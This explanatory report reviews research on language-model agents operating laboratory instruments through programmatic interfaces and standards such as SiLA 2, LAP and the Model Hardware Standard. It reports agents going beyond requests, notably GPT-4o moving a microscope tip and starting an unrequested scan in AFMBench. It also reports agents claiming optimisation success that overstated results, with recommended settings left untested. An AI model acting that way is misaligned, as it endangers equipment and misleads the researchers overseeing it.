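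The researchers then showed the models a picture with a red crosshair and asked for its coordinates, which they could read from the axes. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was off by less than 5 pixels on average but took more than 30 seconds to answer. GPT-4o was off by 32 pixels. An agent could therefore send the instrument to the wrong place even if it calls the interface correctly.

### Choosing the right process

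Atomic layer deposition builds a thin film in cycles, each of which exposes a surface to two gases in turn. The first gas, the precursor, reacts with the surface until it has filled the available sites. The second, the co-reactant, then prepares the surface for the next layer.

In August 2026, Yanguas-Gil reviewed several tests of language models on this technique. One test used the reactor with the small Python API that researchers had added. Each model received a request and a list of the gases connected to the reactor's channels, and had to return a structured call specifying the channels and the number of cycles. The researchers scored each call by comparing it with the correct one, so they didn't need to run the reactor.

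Some requests were direct instructions, such as "Grow ten cycles of TMA/water", where TMA is the precursor trimethylaluminium. Others gave only the desired material, as in "Grow ten cycles of alumina", so the model had to know which gases produce it. Each model attempted each of the 30 requests of this second type five times. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Model | Following an instruction | Identifying the process |
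|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| o1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| o3 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.82 |

Six of the nine models followed instructions perfectly, but none identified every process. The models did worse on processes that rarely appear in the literature and on counterintuitive ones, such as using an oxidising gas to grow a pure metal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lower than the older Claude Sonnet 4 on both types of request.

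A mistake in identifying the process can be hard for software to catch. If the model picks channel 3 instead of channel 2, the call is still in the right format and both channels exist, so the reactor could run it and grow the wrong film.

### Knowing when an experiment has worked

An agent that optimises a process also has to use each result to choose the next experiment. An earlier study, *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026), tested this on a simulated reactor. The agent had to find the shortest doses of the two gases that would still grow a nearly complete layer in each cycle.

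For the simplest processes in the simulation, the growth per cycle is

*G* = *G*₀ × (1 − exp(−*k*₁*t*₁)) × (1 − exp(−*k*₂*t*₂)) / (1 − exp(−*k*₁*t*₁ − *k*₂*t*₂))

where *G*₀ is the growth after very long doses, *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the lengths of the two doses, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ describe how quickly each gas reacts. In one fast process, *k*₁ is 5 per second and *k*₂ is 4 per second. Two doses of 0.2 seconds then give only 42% of the full growth, while two doses of 2 seconds give more than 99.9%. The agent didn't know the formula's values and saw only the growth that each experiment produced.

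The study covered five processes, two models (o3 and GPT-5) and two starting guesses (0.2 and 2 seconds), with ten runs of each combination. In 199 of the 200 runs, the agent reported that it had optimised the process. It usually needed about 15 experiments or fewer, similar to the number human experts use.

Those reports of success somewhat overstated the results. The median run fell 2% short of full growth, but about a quarter of the runs fell short by at least 4% with GPT-5 or 5% with o3. Results also depended on the starting guess. On the slowest process, GPT-5 reported success every time, but it averaged 99% of full growth when it started from 2 seconds and 86% when it started from 0.2 seconds.

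The agent also didn't always test its final answer. In one set of ten runs with o3, it had never tried three of the settings it recommended. In another set, it had never tried four of them.

It was harder for the agent to recognise a process with no optimum, in which the film keeps growing for as long as the precursor flows. The prompt described this possibility, but o3 detected it in only 3 of 10 runs when the extra growth was 3 ångströms (0.3 nanometres) a minute. It did so in 6 of 10 runs at 4.8 ångströms a minute and 5 of 10 at 6.

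At the lowest rate, a one-second dose adds 0.05 ångströms to a normal layer of 1 ångström, an increase that is easy to overlook. A ten-second dose adds 0.5 ångströms. The runs that tried longer doses were more likely to detect the problem, so Yanguas-Gil blames the agent's choice of experiments more than its reasoning about the results. A laboratory could reduce both kinds of error with ordinary code that requires one very long dose and a test of the final settings before accepting an answer.

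Yanguas-Gil sees no significant advantage in using a language model over conventional algorithms if the only goal is to optimise a well-behaved process. Its advantage is that it can respond to many different requests in ordinary language.

### Teaching an agent on the job

Users can correct some of an agent's mistakes by explaining what it should have done. In *Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job*, Vriza, Prince and colleagues (2025) tested this at Argonne National Laboratory on an X-ray nanoprobe, which maps a sample with a very narrow beam, and on a robot that makes polymer films.

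The system divided the work among several agents. One wrote Python code to control the instrument, another reviewed the code, and a third interpreted images. When a user gave advice, a background agent decided whether it was useful enough to store in a database alongside the problem it solved. The system added stored advice to the prompt when a similar task came up, without changing the underlying model.

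Each instrument had three tasks:

| Difficulty | X-ray nanoprobe | Film-making robot |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Scan an area of 100 by 100 micrometres | Move a vial to a clamp |
| Medium | Find a particle in an image and move the beam to it | Move a substrate to the coating station and hold it there by suction |
| Hard | Compare two types of image, then move the beam to a bright, isolated particle | Find the best coating conditions in a scientific paper and make a film |

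Vriza and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 and o3, with four trials of each nanoprobe task. Even the easy scan required some inference, because the user gave the area's size but not its start and end positions. On the hard task, only o3 consistently combined the two images and found the right coordinates. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had trouble reading the axes.

User advice helped the models call the right function with the right parameters but did little to improve how they read images. If a model misreads a particle's position, it will send the beam to the wrong place even after learning the correct command.

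The robot tasks mainly tested whether agents could put steps in order. Vriza and colleagues removed the ready-made routines and gave the agents only basic commands and a map of the equipment. Without stored corrections to draw on, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 could move a vial, but every model did much worse on the longer tasks. All of them improved once they could use stored corrections, and GPT-4o became reliable on all three tasks. The reasoning model o3 often invented commands when moving the vial, but it outperformed the other models on the hardest task when it had the corrections.

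The researchers tested the agent on the same tasks with and without teaching, so the improvement shows that an agent can repeat a procedure someone has corrected. It is weaker evidence that the agent could apply the lesson to a different procedure. A person also approved the code before the robot ran it.

### When an agent does more than the user asked

The Artificially Intelligent Lab Assistant (AILA) controls an atomic force microscope. Mandal, Soni and colleagues tested it on AFMBench, a set of 100 tasks, in *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (2025). Unlike the deposition tests, AFMBench used a real instrument.

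AILA has a planner that passes each request to one of two agents. One agent finds sample code in the microscope's documentation, adapts it and runs it. The other analyses the images. The researchers tested AILA with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, running each task three times and giving half a point for a partly correct result.

GPT-4o scored 65% overall. It scored 88.3% on the 50 tasks that needed only the documentation, such as setting the width of an image or withdrawing the tip. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored nearly as high on those tasks, at 85.3%, but much lower on the rest. Its most common mistake was giving a task to the wrong agent, which happened in 28.3% of all runs.

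With GPT-4o, 29% of runs failed outright, most often because of faulty code (21.7% of runs). AILA's agent had to write working Python for each action, whereas the models in the *EAA* test only had to fill in the parameters of a finished tool, which leaves less room for mistakes.

In some failures, the agent did more than the user had asked. In one case, a user asked GPT-4o to change the cantilever, the tiny arm that carries the tip, in the microscope's software. The agent changed the setting, but it also moved the tip to the surface and started a scan, and it reported all three actions in its final message. Mandal and colleagues call this behaviour "sleepwalking" and consider the tip movement potentially risky.

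AILA's permanent instructions may have contributed. They describe how to capture an image: set the parameters, approach the tip "if directed to do so", then scan. AILA may have mistaken a change of settings for the start of this procedure, which would lead to roughly what it did.

It isn't clear how often GPT-4o went beyond its instructions. Mandal and colleagues report errors in following instructions in 15% of runs, but adding the other types of error gives about 38%, not the stated total of 29%. If that total and the other figures are correct, and no run is counted twice, errors in following instructions occurred in about 6% of runs. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, so neither figure is a good guide to how current models behave.

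Later evidence comes from *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (Johnson and Abshire, 2026), a study of agents on an X-ray microscope. Systems with two agents often exceeded limits on time or on the number of calls, which Johnson and Abshire connect with the earlier observation that agents keep acting when a task is effectively complete. This doesn't show that AILA's specific error is still common, because an agent can exceed these limits without making a dangerous movement.

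The two studies also differ on whether using several agents helps. On ten of the AFMBench tasks, GPT-4o scored 70% with AILA's usual multi-agent design and 58% when a single agent had all the tools. In a much larger study, Johnson and Abshire found no consistent benefit from adding agents.

### Predicting success on a new task

Johnson and Abshire work for ZEISS, which makes the Versa microscopes they used. These microscopes take X-ray images of a sample from many angles and combine them into a three-dimensional picture. The agents controlled the microscopes through MCP servers, with tools for moving the sample, taking images, calculating positions and running Python code.

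The researchers wrote 53 tests. Nineteen covered single actions, such as moving an axis, and others covered long workflows that included taking and analysing images. The researchers also created 105 agent setups, which differed in the number of agents, the documents they could consult and the underlying model (Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.1). They recorded 1,949 runs across simulators and real microscopes.

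Almost every working setup passed many of the single-action tests, but most setups failed several of the long workflows. To pass, an agent might need to produce the right measurement, call the expected tools and stay within limits on time and calls, depending on the test. Single-agent systems often failed because they finished the task without using the expected tool, so a failure in this benchmark doesn't always mean that the scientific result was wrong.

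The researchers then tested whether past results could predict which setups would pass. They trained a random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees, and measured its predictions by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen successful run a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

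The model's AUC was 0.78 for new setups on tests in its training data, but 0.55 for tests outside it. The model had mostly learned which tests were difficult, and was poor at predicting which setup would do best on a new test.

This result concerns the predictions and doesn't show that the agents failed unfamiliar tasks. The agents were able to do useful work outside the benchmark. Johnson and Abshire gave selected setups five additional tasks on a real microscope, using a 3D-printed plastic cube. The agent had to position the cube, measure its sides to within 1 or 2 mm, find the right exposure to within a quarter of a second, run a scan and count the internal holes wider than 1 mm.

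In successful runs, the agent completed the whole sequence. Counting the holes was the least reliable step over three repeats, because the agent wrote new image-analysis code each time. Moving the sample and calculating its position were more reliable, because tested tools did the calculations. Johnson and Abshire recommend making a tested tool for any calculation a laboratory needs repeatedly.

Giving the agents a database of documents to consult didn't help much. A setup with no database did about as well on the 53 tests as the best setup, which used a heavily reduced database. Some documents in the original database described tools that no longer existed.

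The software changed during the study, and not every setup attempted every test, so some apparent differences between setups may have other causes. The study's practical advice is still sensible. A laboratory can use a benchmark to compare setups on its tasks and to check that an update hasn't broken anything, but it should test any new type of measurement directly before relying on an agent for it.

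### Checking the plan first

An agent can also prepare a complete procedure for software or a person to check before any equipment moves. *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a chemist's request into steps for a liquid-handling robot and corrects its own mistakes. Preparing an experiment for this robot can take a scientist and an engineer weeks, according to *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026), a news release from the team's employer, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory.

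Panapitiya says in the release that AutoLabs correctly translated all five test experiments, which involved tasks such as mixing, heating and stirring. That is a small test, and Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Inside AutoLabs* that the system still needs an expert to oversee it.

A second model can do some of the checking. In *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (2026), one model converts a written procedure into a structured form, and fixed rules turn that into commands for the robot. A different model looks for missing or out-of-order steps and wrong parameters, and sends any errors back for correction. The researchers used the system to run a Bradford assay, a common test for the amount of protein in a sample.

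Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026), in *From Prompts to Protocols*, built an agent into laboratory orchestration software, which checks each procedure automatically. In three simulated laboratories, the agent produced a successful procedure on its first attempt 97% of the time. This is higher than most of the scores for controlling an instrument step by step, but the agent only had to write a valid procedure. A valid procedure could still be a poor experiment or fail on real equipment.

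### How the errors differ from those of screen agents

Agents can make the same broad types of error through programmatic interfaces and through the screen, but often for different reasons. The table shows how each type can arise.

| Error | Through a programmatic interface | Through the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter | The agent chooses the wrong gas channel | The agent types the right value into the wrong field |
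| Wrong order | The agent releases a substrate before the coating station is holding it | The agent clicks Start before the new settings have taken effect |
| Misread data | The agent takes the wrong coordinates from an image | The agent thinks a blurred live image is in focus |
| Unrequested action | The agent starts a scan after changing a setting | The agent hits the button next to the one it intended |

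An agent working on the screen can set a wrong parameter or take an unrequested action because it missed a click, even if its plan is correct. When an agent takes an unrequested action through a programmatic interface, it has usually chosen to do so. Better grounding could prevent missed clicks, but it would not have stopped AILA from scanning.

Programmatic control has its own technical errors, such as code that doesn't run. These are often the easiest to fix because the agent gets an error message and can try again. AILA's agents could make up to 20 attempts. A plausible but wrong value is more serious because the call succeeds and nothing alerts the agent. When an agent works through the screen, the wrong value may be visible in the next screenshot.

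Agents can misread images with either kind of interface, but a tool can sometimes measure what the agent would otherwise judge by eye. For example, when the agent in *EAA* focused a microscope, a tool scanned across a thin line and calculated its apparent width. The agent only had to look for the lens position that made the line narrowest.

Good tools may also help agents with alignment, which was among the hardest tasks for the screen agents in LabOSBench. *An Agentic Artificially Intelligent X-ray Scientist* describes an agent that uses MCP to plan and run experimental tasks, analyse the results and try again. According to the Texas Materials Institute, the study focused on aligning samples at synchrotrons. LabOSBench tested other kinds of alignment, so comparing the two doesn't prove that the interface made alignment easier.

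None of these studies ran the same instrument task through both a programmatic interface and the screen, and their scores can't be compared directly. GPT-4o's 65% on AFMBench comes from a real microscope and includes half points, while GPT-5.5's 0.726 on LabOSBench comes from simulators and single subtasks. The deposition scores measure whether a call matches the correct one, and an agent can fail the ZEISS tests for using an unexpected tool.

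The closest comparison of the two kinds of control is ScienceBoard's experiment with the biochemistry program, in which two of three models completed fewer tasks without the command line. But that program wasn't controlling an instrument. The Cary spectrophotometer would allow a more direct test because it has both a scripting language and a GUI. Researchers could have the same model measure the same samples through each interface, then compare the spectra, the time taken and the number of times a person had to help.

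## Can standards or agent-written software supply a missing interface?

A standard can make it quicker to connect an instrument that already accepts commands from other programs, but it can't add that ability to an instrument that lacks it. To control such an instrument, a laboratory needs either the manufacturer's help or software that operates the screen. Agents can now write much of this software, so a missing interface is less of an obstacle than it used to be, though someone still has to test the software and keep it working.

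### SiLA 2 and OPC UA LADS

Laboratories had standards for instrument software well before they had AI agents. SiLA 2 (Standardization in Lab Automation) dates from 2018, and Zhu and colleagues call it the most mature open standard for connecting laboratory instruments. A device that supports SiLA 2 announces itself on the laboratory's network, so other programs can find it without anyone entering an address. It also describes its commands, the type of each parameter, and the readings that a program can follow as they change.

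For the absorption scan on the Cary spectrophotometer, such a description might include a Scan command, which takes two numbers for the ends of the range, and a progress reading that updates during the 50-second scan.

OPC UA is an industrial standard for describing machines and sharing data between them securely. LADS (Laboratory and Analytical Device Standard) extends it to laboratories. It divides a device into functional units and defines the states they can be in, how a program manages their procedures and how they report results. The procedures come from templates, and Zhu and colleagues object that a program can't compose a new one during a run.

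There seems to be no published count of the instruments that support either standard, so it is hard to tell how far they have spread. ChemOS 2.0 controls its devices through SiLA 2, and UniteLabs publishes its own SiLA 2 library. noze found that developers were still updating the official SiLA 2 code in August 2026, with versions for Python, C#, C++, Rust and Java. But SiLA 2's code repositories had only ten to twenty stars each, compared with about 27,000 for LeRobot, a robotics library. Stars are a rough sign of how many developers follow a project. Zhu and colleagues list five kinds of connection to A-Lab's devices, and neither SiLA 2 nor OPC UA is among them.

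Both standards assume a client program whose author knows in advance which commands to send. According to Zhu and colleagues, SiLA 2 has no way to state a device's safety limits, reserve the device for one user, attach an uncertainty to a result, or match a goal given in ordinary language to what the device can do. They may be overstating SiLA 2's limits, because they are proposing a protocol that would do all of this and they overstated the limits of MCP's schemas.

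SiLA 2 defines how a device should make its functions available to other programs, but somebody has to write the software that does this. If the instrument is closed, that software still needs a way to communicate with it.

### How the Model Hardware Standard works

The Model Hardware Standard (MHS) is a newer specification written with agents in mind. Anthropic began it with the Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia, and opened a research preview to selected laboratories and manufacturers on 27 August 2026. Any company's model can use it.

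Each device gets a driver built around two operations. "Read" returns a value, such as the current temperature, and "write" sets one. The driver also makes the device discoverable to agents and other devices on the network, using a standard format as SiLA 2 does.

The main difference from the older standards is how the driver describes the device. A user can add plain-language tags with facts that the code doesn't contain, such as the weight of a robot arm, and an agent can help by interviewing the user about the equipment. The driver then generates a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what a program can adjust and which safety limits the driver enforces. For the Cary, a tag might record that the lamps need half an hour to warm up. SiLA 2's typed descriptions have no obvious place for that kind of advice.

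An agent can then control the device by making tool calls through MCP, typing commands at a command line, or writing a code file that chains many driver commands together. A code file suits long runs and operations too fast for a model to think about one by one. For example, after Claude worked out how to align a laser using a camera, it wrote a script that did the alignment with a single command.

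### QuEra's laser

QuEra, which builds quantum computers from neutral atoms, ran the best-documented pilot. Its machines control the atoms with lasers that must stay at an exact frequency. A feedback loop holds each laser there, a state called a lock. Vibration or a temperature change can break the lock, which stops the computer.

Recovery is difficult because the laser can settle at any of several nearby frequencies, where it looks locked but is useless. Someone has to push a coarse control far enough to free the laser, ease it back to catch the right frequency, and check the wavelength against an absolute reference. According to QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026), this takes an expert 5 to 10 minutes, and in the past the expert sometimes had to drive to the laboratory at night.

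QuEra (2026) says in a press release that four specialists had spent two to three weeks writing a recovery script, which handled only the faults they had thought of. noze reports that this script worked 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt.

The team then gave the problem to Claude, which worked on a dedicated test laser through MHS. noze describes a cycle with four roles, and a fresh copy of the model took each one:

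1. Propose a way to make recovery faster or more reliable.
2. Write the change into the script.
3. Run the script on the laser and log every step.
4. Read the log and decide what to change next.

The cycle ran hundreds of times overnight. The most useful result was a restructured script that reads the instruments first and adjusts only the controls that could make a difference. The old script followed a fixed sequence.

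QuEra tested the finished script, with no agent involved, on seven kinds of disturbance, running 100 trials of each. The script received no information about the cause. It restored the right frequency in 695 of 700 trials, or 99.3%. Recovery took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds for the easier faults and about 10 to 14 seconds for the hardest. QuEra traces the five failures to a single problem with the test equipment, and the script did not falsely report success in any of them.

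The 99.3% is therefore the success rate of an ordinary program that an agent wrote. It shouldn't be compared with the scores of agents that operate an instrument step by step.

QuEra chose the seven disturbances, so they may not represent those in a working laboratory. But the laser also jumped to a wrong frequency 43 times by itself during the pilot, and the system recovered automatically every time. With only 43 cases, the true success rate could still be as low as about 93% (a one-sided 95% bound).

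Claude also tuned the feedback loop, which has 12 interacting settings. It made about 12,500 evaluations and measured the full noise spectrum after each adjustment. Before the tuning, the lock dropped 1.6 times an hour. It did not drop during the 19-hour test that followed, when the earlier rate would have produced about 30 drops.

QuEra checked the result with a separate instrument that the optimisation could not influence, comparing Claude's settings with a specialist's manual tune. The two performed equally well except near 220 kHz, where the manual tune had left a source of noise that doesn't show up on the instruments people normally watch. The tuning procedure still needs the agent, because QuEra hasn't yet turned it into a standalone program.

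People did much of the work. QuEra's engineers reviewed every step, and one of them more than once stopped the agent from pursuing results that looked right but weren't. noze adds that Claude could not diagnose faults in the physical hardware.

### The pilots in biology

Carnegie Mellon University's pilot connected a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras, which ran on three computers with incompatible interfaces. According to noze, writing the drivers and the coordinating program took about eight hours. A vendor usually needs several weeks for such a setup.

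The researchers first created six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unresponsive device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved. This is encouraging, but six faults are a small sample.

The agent then ran a dose-response experiment, which measures an effect at a series of concentrations and fits a curve to the results. The first plate had a top concentration of 200 µg/mL. The readings reached their maximum too early, and the curve fitted poorly, with an R² below 0.9 (1 is a perfect fit). The agent discarded the plate, lowered the top concentration to 100 µg/mL, ran a new plate and accepted the result without help. The researchers report that such experiments became about three times faster.

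Here the agent judged a result and changed the experiment, which goes beyond writing a script. However, the account covers only one such correction and doesn't show how often the agent would reject a good plate or accept a bad one.

Janelia's pilot was about coordinating the devices in a microscopy setup. Virginie Ruetten previously had to launch the setup's seven vendor programs in a fixed order. noze says MHS replaced them with a single table of the devices' current states, held in memory that every program can read. A new device needs one connection to the table instead of separate connections to the other devices. Ruetten says adding a camera used to take days and now takes minutes.

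Arco Bast, another Janelia scientist, came up with the idea for the shared table. Buntz (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* that Bast used MHS to move a microscope across a sample of neurons, change its depth and capture side views in real time.

The biotech company Genentech tested MHS on the BCA assay, which measures the total protein in a sample. Claude had to find the best pipetting speeds for water and for bovine serum albumin, a more viscous protein solution. It chose about 140 µL per second for water and 10 µL per second for the protein solution, which Genentech's automation experts considered reasonable. Claude also recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a pipette tip or detect the liquid.

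Claude handled foam badly. Bubbles in the protein solution interfered with the liquid-level sensors and distorted the measured volumes, and Claude treated the resulting errors as software bugs. It retried in the same well with different parameters, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. The researchers had to explain that the problem was physical and tell Claude to move to a clean well and mix less. Claude followed this advice for the rest of the run, and the lesson became part of a reusable skill.

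The interface worked correctly throughout. The agent received the errors and could send any command it needed, but it didn't know what the errors meant in a real liquid. A tag in the driver could have warned it about foam, but no one had written one.

In another pilot, Tetsuwan Scientific, which makes software for automated biology, connected MHS to its own platform and used discovery to address the same kind of problem. When a camera detected bubbles in a tube, the system searched the laboratory for other connected devices, found a centrifuge and asked a person whether to spin the tube gently.

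### What the pilots leave open

Anthropic says MHS reduces integration time from weeks or months to "hours or minutes". The pilot results support hours more than minutes. Carnegie Mellon needed about eight hours for its setup, and a student at the University of Washington connected six instruments in under a week. Janelia reported minutes, but for adding a camera to a system that already worked.

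None of the pilots separates the effect of the standard from the effect of the agent. Claude might have written an equally good recovery script for QuEra using an ordinary Python library for the same laser controls. A fair test would give the same agent the same instruments with and without MHS, but no partner reports one. The partners were also early users, and Anthropic published their results at the launch, so less successful projects may be missing.

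MHS's most important restriction is that it does not yet work with hardware that lacks a programming interface. Alek Kemeny of Anthropic told Forlini (*Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*, 2026) that the company is working with manufacturers to build the necessary interface into new products and to add MHS to existing ones. A laboratory with a ten-year-old closed instrument may have to wait a long time for this or replace the instrument.

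Carnegie Mellon's plate reader, which has only a screen interface, seems to contradict the restriction. noze doesn't explain how the driver connected to it. Presumably the researchers wrote a script that clicks through the reader's software and built the driver on top of that script. If so, the agent could use simple commands, but the connection would still have all the weaknesses of a screen script.

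Some manufacturers are adding support. MBF Bioscience is testing an MHS driver for ScanImage, its software for laser-scanning microscopes. The driver is not yet available to customers. Through the driver, an agent can set up a scan, receive images as they arrive and change a short list of settings during the run, so it could notice a problem before the scan ends.

As of the end of August 2026, Anthropic had not published the specification itself, although it plans to open-source the standard after the preview. Until then, other developers can't check what a driver has to guarantee.

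### LAP and schema-bound control

Zhu and colleagues' Lab Agent Protocol (LAP), which they published in June 2026, is open to inspection but exists only on paper. It would sit above standards such as SiLA 2 and specifies four additions:

- An InstrumentCard, digitally signed, describes what the instrument can do, its physical limits and its calibration.
- A reservation gives one user exclusive access to an instrument or sample.
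- A safety fence holds back hazardous or irreversible actions until an operator confirms them.
- A MeasurementResult gives every value a unit, a calibration reference and an uncertainty.

The operator's confirmation applies only to one task with one set of parameters. LAP ties it to a hash, a short code that is calculated from the parameters and changes if any of them does. If an operator approves heating a furnace to 900 °C and the agent then requests 1,100 °C, the hash no longer matches and the approval is void.

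LAP also has states for situations that ordinary software doesn't face, such as waiting for a sample or pausing after an equipment fault. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the protocol by working through an imaginary series of experiments from start to finish. They have not implemented or tested it, and they acknowledge that their argument for it is based on its design.

dos Reis and Dravid have written working software for a narrower purpose. Their server offers an agent 30 MCP tools for an electron microscope. Each request goes through three stages. The agent sends a tool call, the server compares every value with the schema, and only a valid request continues to the microscope's software. A request for a tilt of 95°, for example, returns an error that names the field and its limits of −80° to 80°.

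The tools work through an adapter, the part a programmer has to write for each make of microscope. The adapter lists which of 24 groups of functions the microscope supports. An agent starts by requesting this list, and any call to a missing function returns "UNSUPPORTED". This lets a stored procedure run on different microscopes, or stop with a clear reason.

The server also handles analyses that continue while the microscope is running. The agent has separate tools to start an analysis, check its progress, collect the result and stop it, so it doesn't have to wait for a single long call to finish.

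Dos Reis and Dravid tested all this on a simulated microscope. The software passed all 120 tests that involved no language model. In another 15 tests, where a model running on a local computer used the tools, it passed 12 to 15, depending on the run. These results show that the checks work and that a fairly small model can use the tools, but not that a real microscope would carry out the commands properly, which dos Reis and Dravid leave to separate work.

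Like MHS, schema-bound control needs an existing way for the adapter to send commands to the microscope. It adds a check on each value, which a laboratory could adopt without waiting for an industry standard.

### Agents that write the driver

If an instrument accepts commands but nobody has written code for it, an agent can often write the code from the manual. In *Toward Full Autonomous Laboratory Instrumentation Control with Large Language Models*, Xie, He and Castellanos-Gomez (2025) used ChatGPT to connect two commercial devices, a motorised stage and a source meter, which applies a voltage and measures the current. With a light and a detector, the two devices formed a camera that records one pixel at a time.

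The source meter was the easier of the two because it uses VISA, a common standard for electronic test equipment that general-purpose libraries support. The stage had a more specialised protocol, so the researchers added information from the manufacturer's documentation to their prompts. They asked ChatGPT to write a small piece of code and then stop, so that they could test it on the equipment before continuing. The finished program mapped the response of a light detector with 24,000 measurements on a 200 by 120 grid.

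They also built an agent that did some of this by itself. It prompted a model for Python code, ran the code on the source meter and sent the output or error message back to the model. It repeated this until it had a script that measured how the current through a light-sensitive resistor changed with the voltage.

Xie and colleagues give no success rates, so this shows only that the method can work. A script can also run without errors and measure the wrong thing. For instance, it might produce a smooth curve from currents recorded before they had settled. A laboratory can catch such mistakes by measuring a component with known properties.

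The method fails if the protocol is secret, because the model has nothing to work from. Xie and colleagues add that language models are too slow for control that needs decisions in under a second. QuEra's pilot avoided this problem by having a language model write a program that makes the quick decisions without the model.

The University of Toronto's Self-Building Labs project, described in DeepTech's *多伦多大学团队提出“自建实验室”* (2026), goes further by letting agents decide which connections are missing. People supply photographs of the laboratory, the models of its devices and any existing control interfaces. One agent turns a scientific goal into experimental steps. Another builds a digital twin (a simulated copy of the laboratory), writes missing interfaces and robot skills, and tests them in the twin. A third looks for dangerous situations in the simulation and writes safety rules.

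In the main demonstration, the system prepared quantum dots (tiny light-emitting crystals). It wrote a program of 236 instructions for a liquid-handling robot, then moved the plate to a sealing machine and an optical reader in 19 coordinated stages. The digital twin wasn't accurate enough for the finest movements, so the robot arm also used cameras and force sensors. People still had to supervise the work and check it on site.

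### Exploring once and saving the procedure

For software with no usable commands, an agent can work out a procedure on the screen and then save it as a script. This combines the flexibility of a screen agent with the speed of a macro. *AutoRPA* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on ordinary graphical programs.

AutoRPA starts with an agent that completes the task by clicking, one step at a time. A second model rewrites each action so that it doesn't depend on screen position. For example, a click at the point (144.5, 278) becomes an instruction to find an editable field labelled "password" and click it. If several fields match, a vision model uses a description to pick one. A third model combines the steps into a function with parameters, conditions and loops.

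AutoRPA then runs the function on earlier tasks. If the function fails, the clicking agent takes over at that point and finishes the task. The builder then uses the recording of the run to correct the code.

On three benchmarks, the saved functions used 82% to 96% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) than an agent that reasons through every step, and completed tasks at least as often. For an instrument that runs the same scan many times a day, the time saved could matter as much as the money saved.

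AutoRPA has two weaknesses for laboratory use. It finds buttons and fields mainly from the accessibility tree or a web page's equivalent, so it would have to rely more on images when instrument software has an incomplete tree. Its repair method also depends on failed attempts being harmless, as they are in a benchmark that can restart the task. On an instrument, a failed attempt may use up the sample, so a laboratory would want the agent to explore with an empty holder or a test sample.

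A saved script can also call a model while it runs. AutoRPA's functions, for example, can use a vision model to read something that appears only as an image. A microscope script could handle the menus and use the model only to judge whether the picture is sharp, although this is one of the tasks that agents do less reliably.

### Command-line wrappers

Another possibility is a command-line wrapper, a small program that lets an agent replace many clicks with one typed command. Sony's tool for the cell sorter was a simple example, since it transferred all the corners of a gate at once. For the Cary, a programmer or agent could write a wrapper that starts a scan through the software's built-in scripting language, waits for the data file and prints the highest absorbance.

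Such a wrapper works well if the desktop program can already read files, run scripts or accept commands from other programs, as data-analysis programs often can. Instrument-control software may allow this for its data but not for the hardware, so an agent could convert saved spectra from the command line but not start a new scan. To start one, the wrapper would have to click the Start button on the screen, just as a screen script does.

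### Choosing between the screen and the command line

Many tasks would benefit from using the screen for the instrument and the command line for files. But a model may not use a command line well. When Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HybridCUA*, gave one to the small open model Qwen3.5-9B, its success rate on the desktop benchmark OSWorld fell from 38.8% to 18.4%. Four other agents lost 2.5 to 11.5 percentage points.

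The researchers then trained the model to choose between the screen and the command line. In the first stage, it learned from 5,000 recorded tasks, some completed on the screen, some from the command line and some with both. In the second, it practised on 3,000 tasks that a program could check. The researchers had labelled each of these tasks by whether the command line gave a clear advantage, based on 16 attempts with the screen alone, 16 with the command line alone and 16 with both.

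The reward for each attempt in the second stage was

*R* = *R*ₐ + 0.1 × *R*ₖ

where *R*ₐ is the reward for completing the task. *R*ₖ is 1 if the model completed the task and its use of the command line matched the label, and 0 otherwise. The training also penalised each command that failed to run.

The table gives the success rate on OSWorld, with the average number of steps per task in brackets.

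| Training | Screen only | Screen and command line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% (31.6) | 18.4% (22.1) |
| Recorded tasks | 44.2% (26.3) | 46.0% (19.8) |
| Recorded tasks and practice | 50.4% (22.1) | 53.6% (14.0) |

The finished model, HybridCUA-9B, scored 14.8 points higher than the original. A model with comparable training but only a screen gained 11.6 points, so most of the improvement came from the training in general. The command line mainly improved speed, reducing the number of steps by more than a third, and added the remaining 3.2 points.

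HybridCUA-9B scored 36.0% on a Windows benchmark, only 4 points more than the original model. This is less encouraging for laboratories, because much instrument software runs on Windows.

The best models of late 2026 score far higher on similar desktop tasks, and many can write and run commands competently, so the drop from 38.8% to 18.4% is probably specific to smaller models. Smaller models still matter where network rules prohibit cloud models.

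None of these tasks involved an instrument. The training rewarded the model for completing tasks and favoured the interface that had succeeded most often, with the number of steps as a tiebreaker. In a laboratory, using the screen may be better even when it is slower, because it may display a warning that a command would not return. A laboratory could set some of these choices by rule, for example by allowing the command line only for exported data.

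### Keeping the connection working

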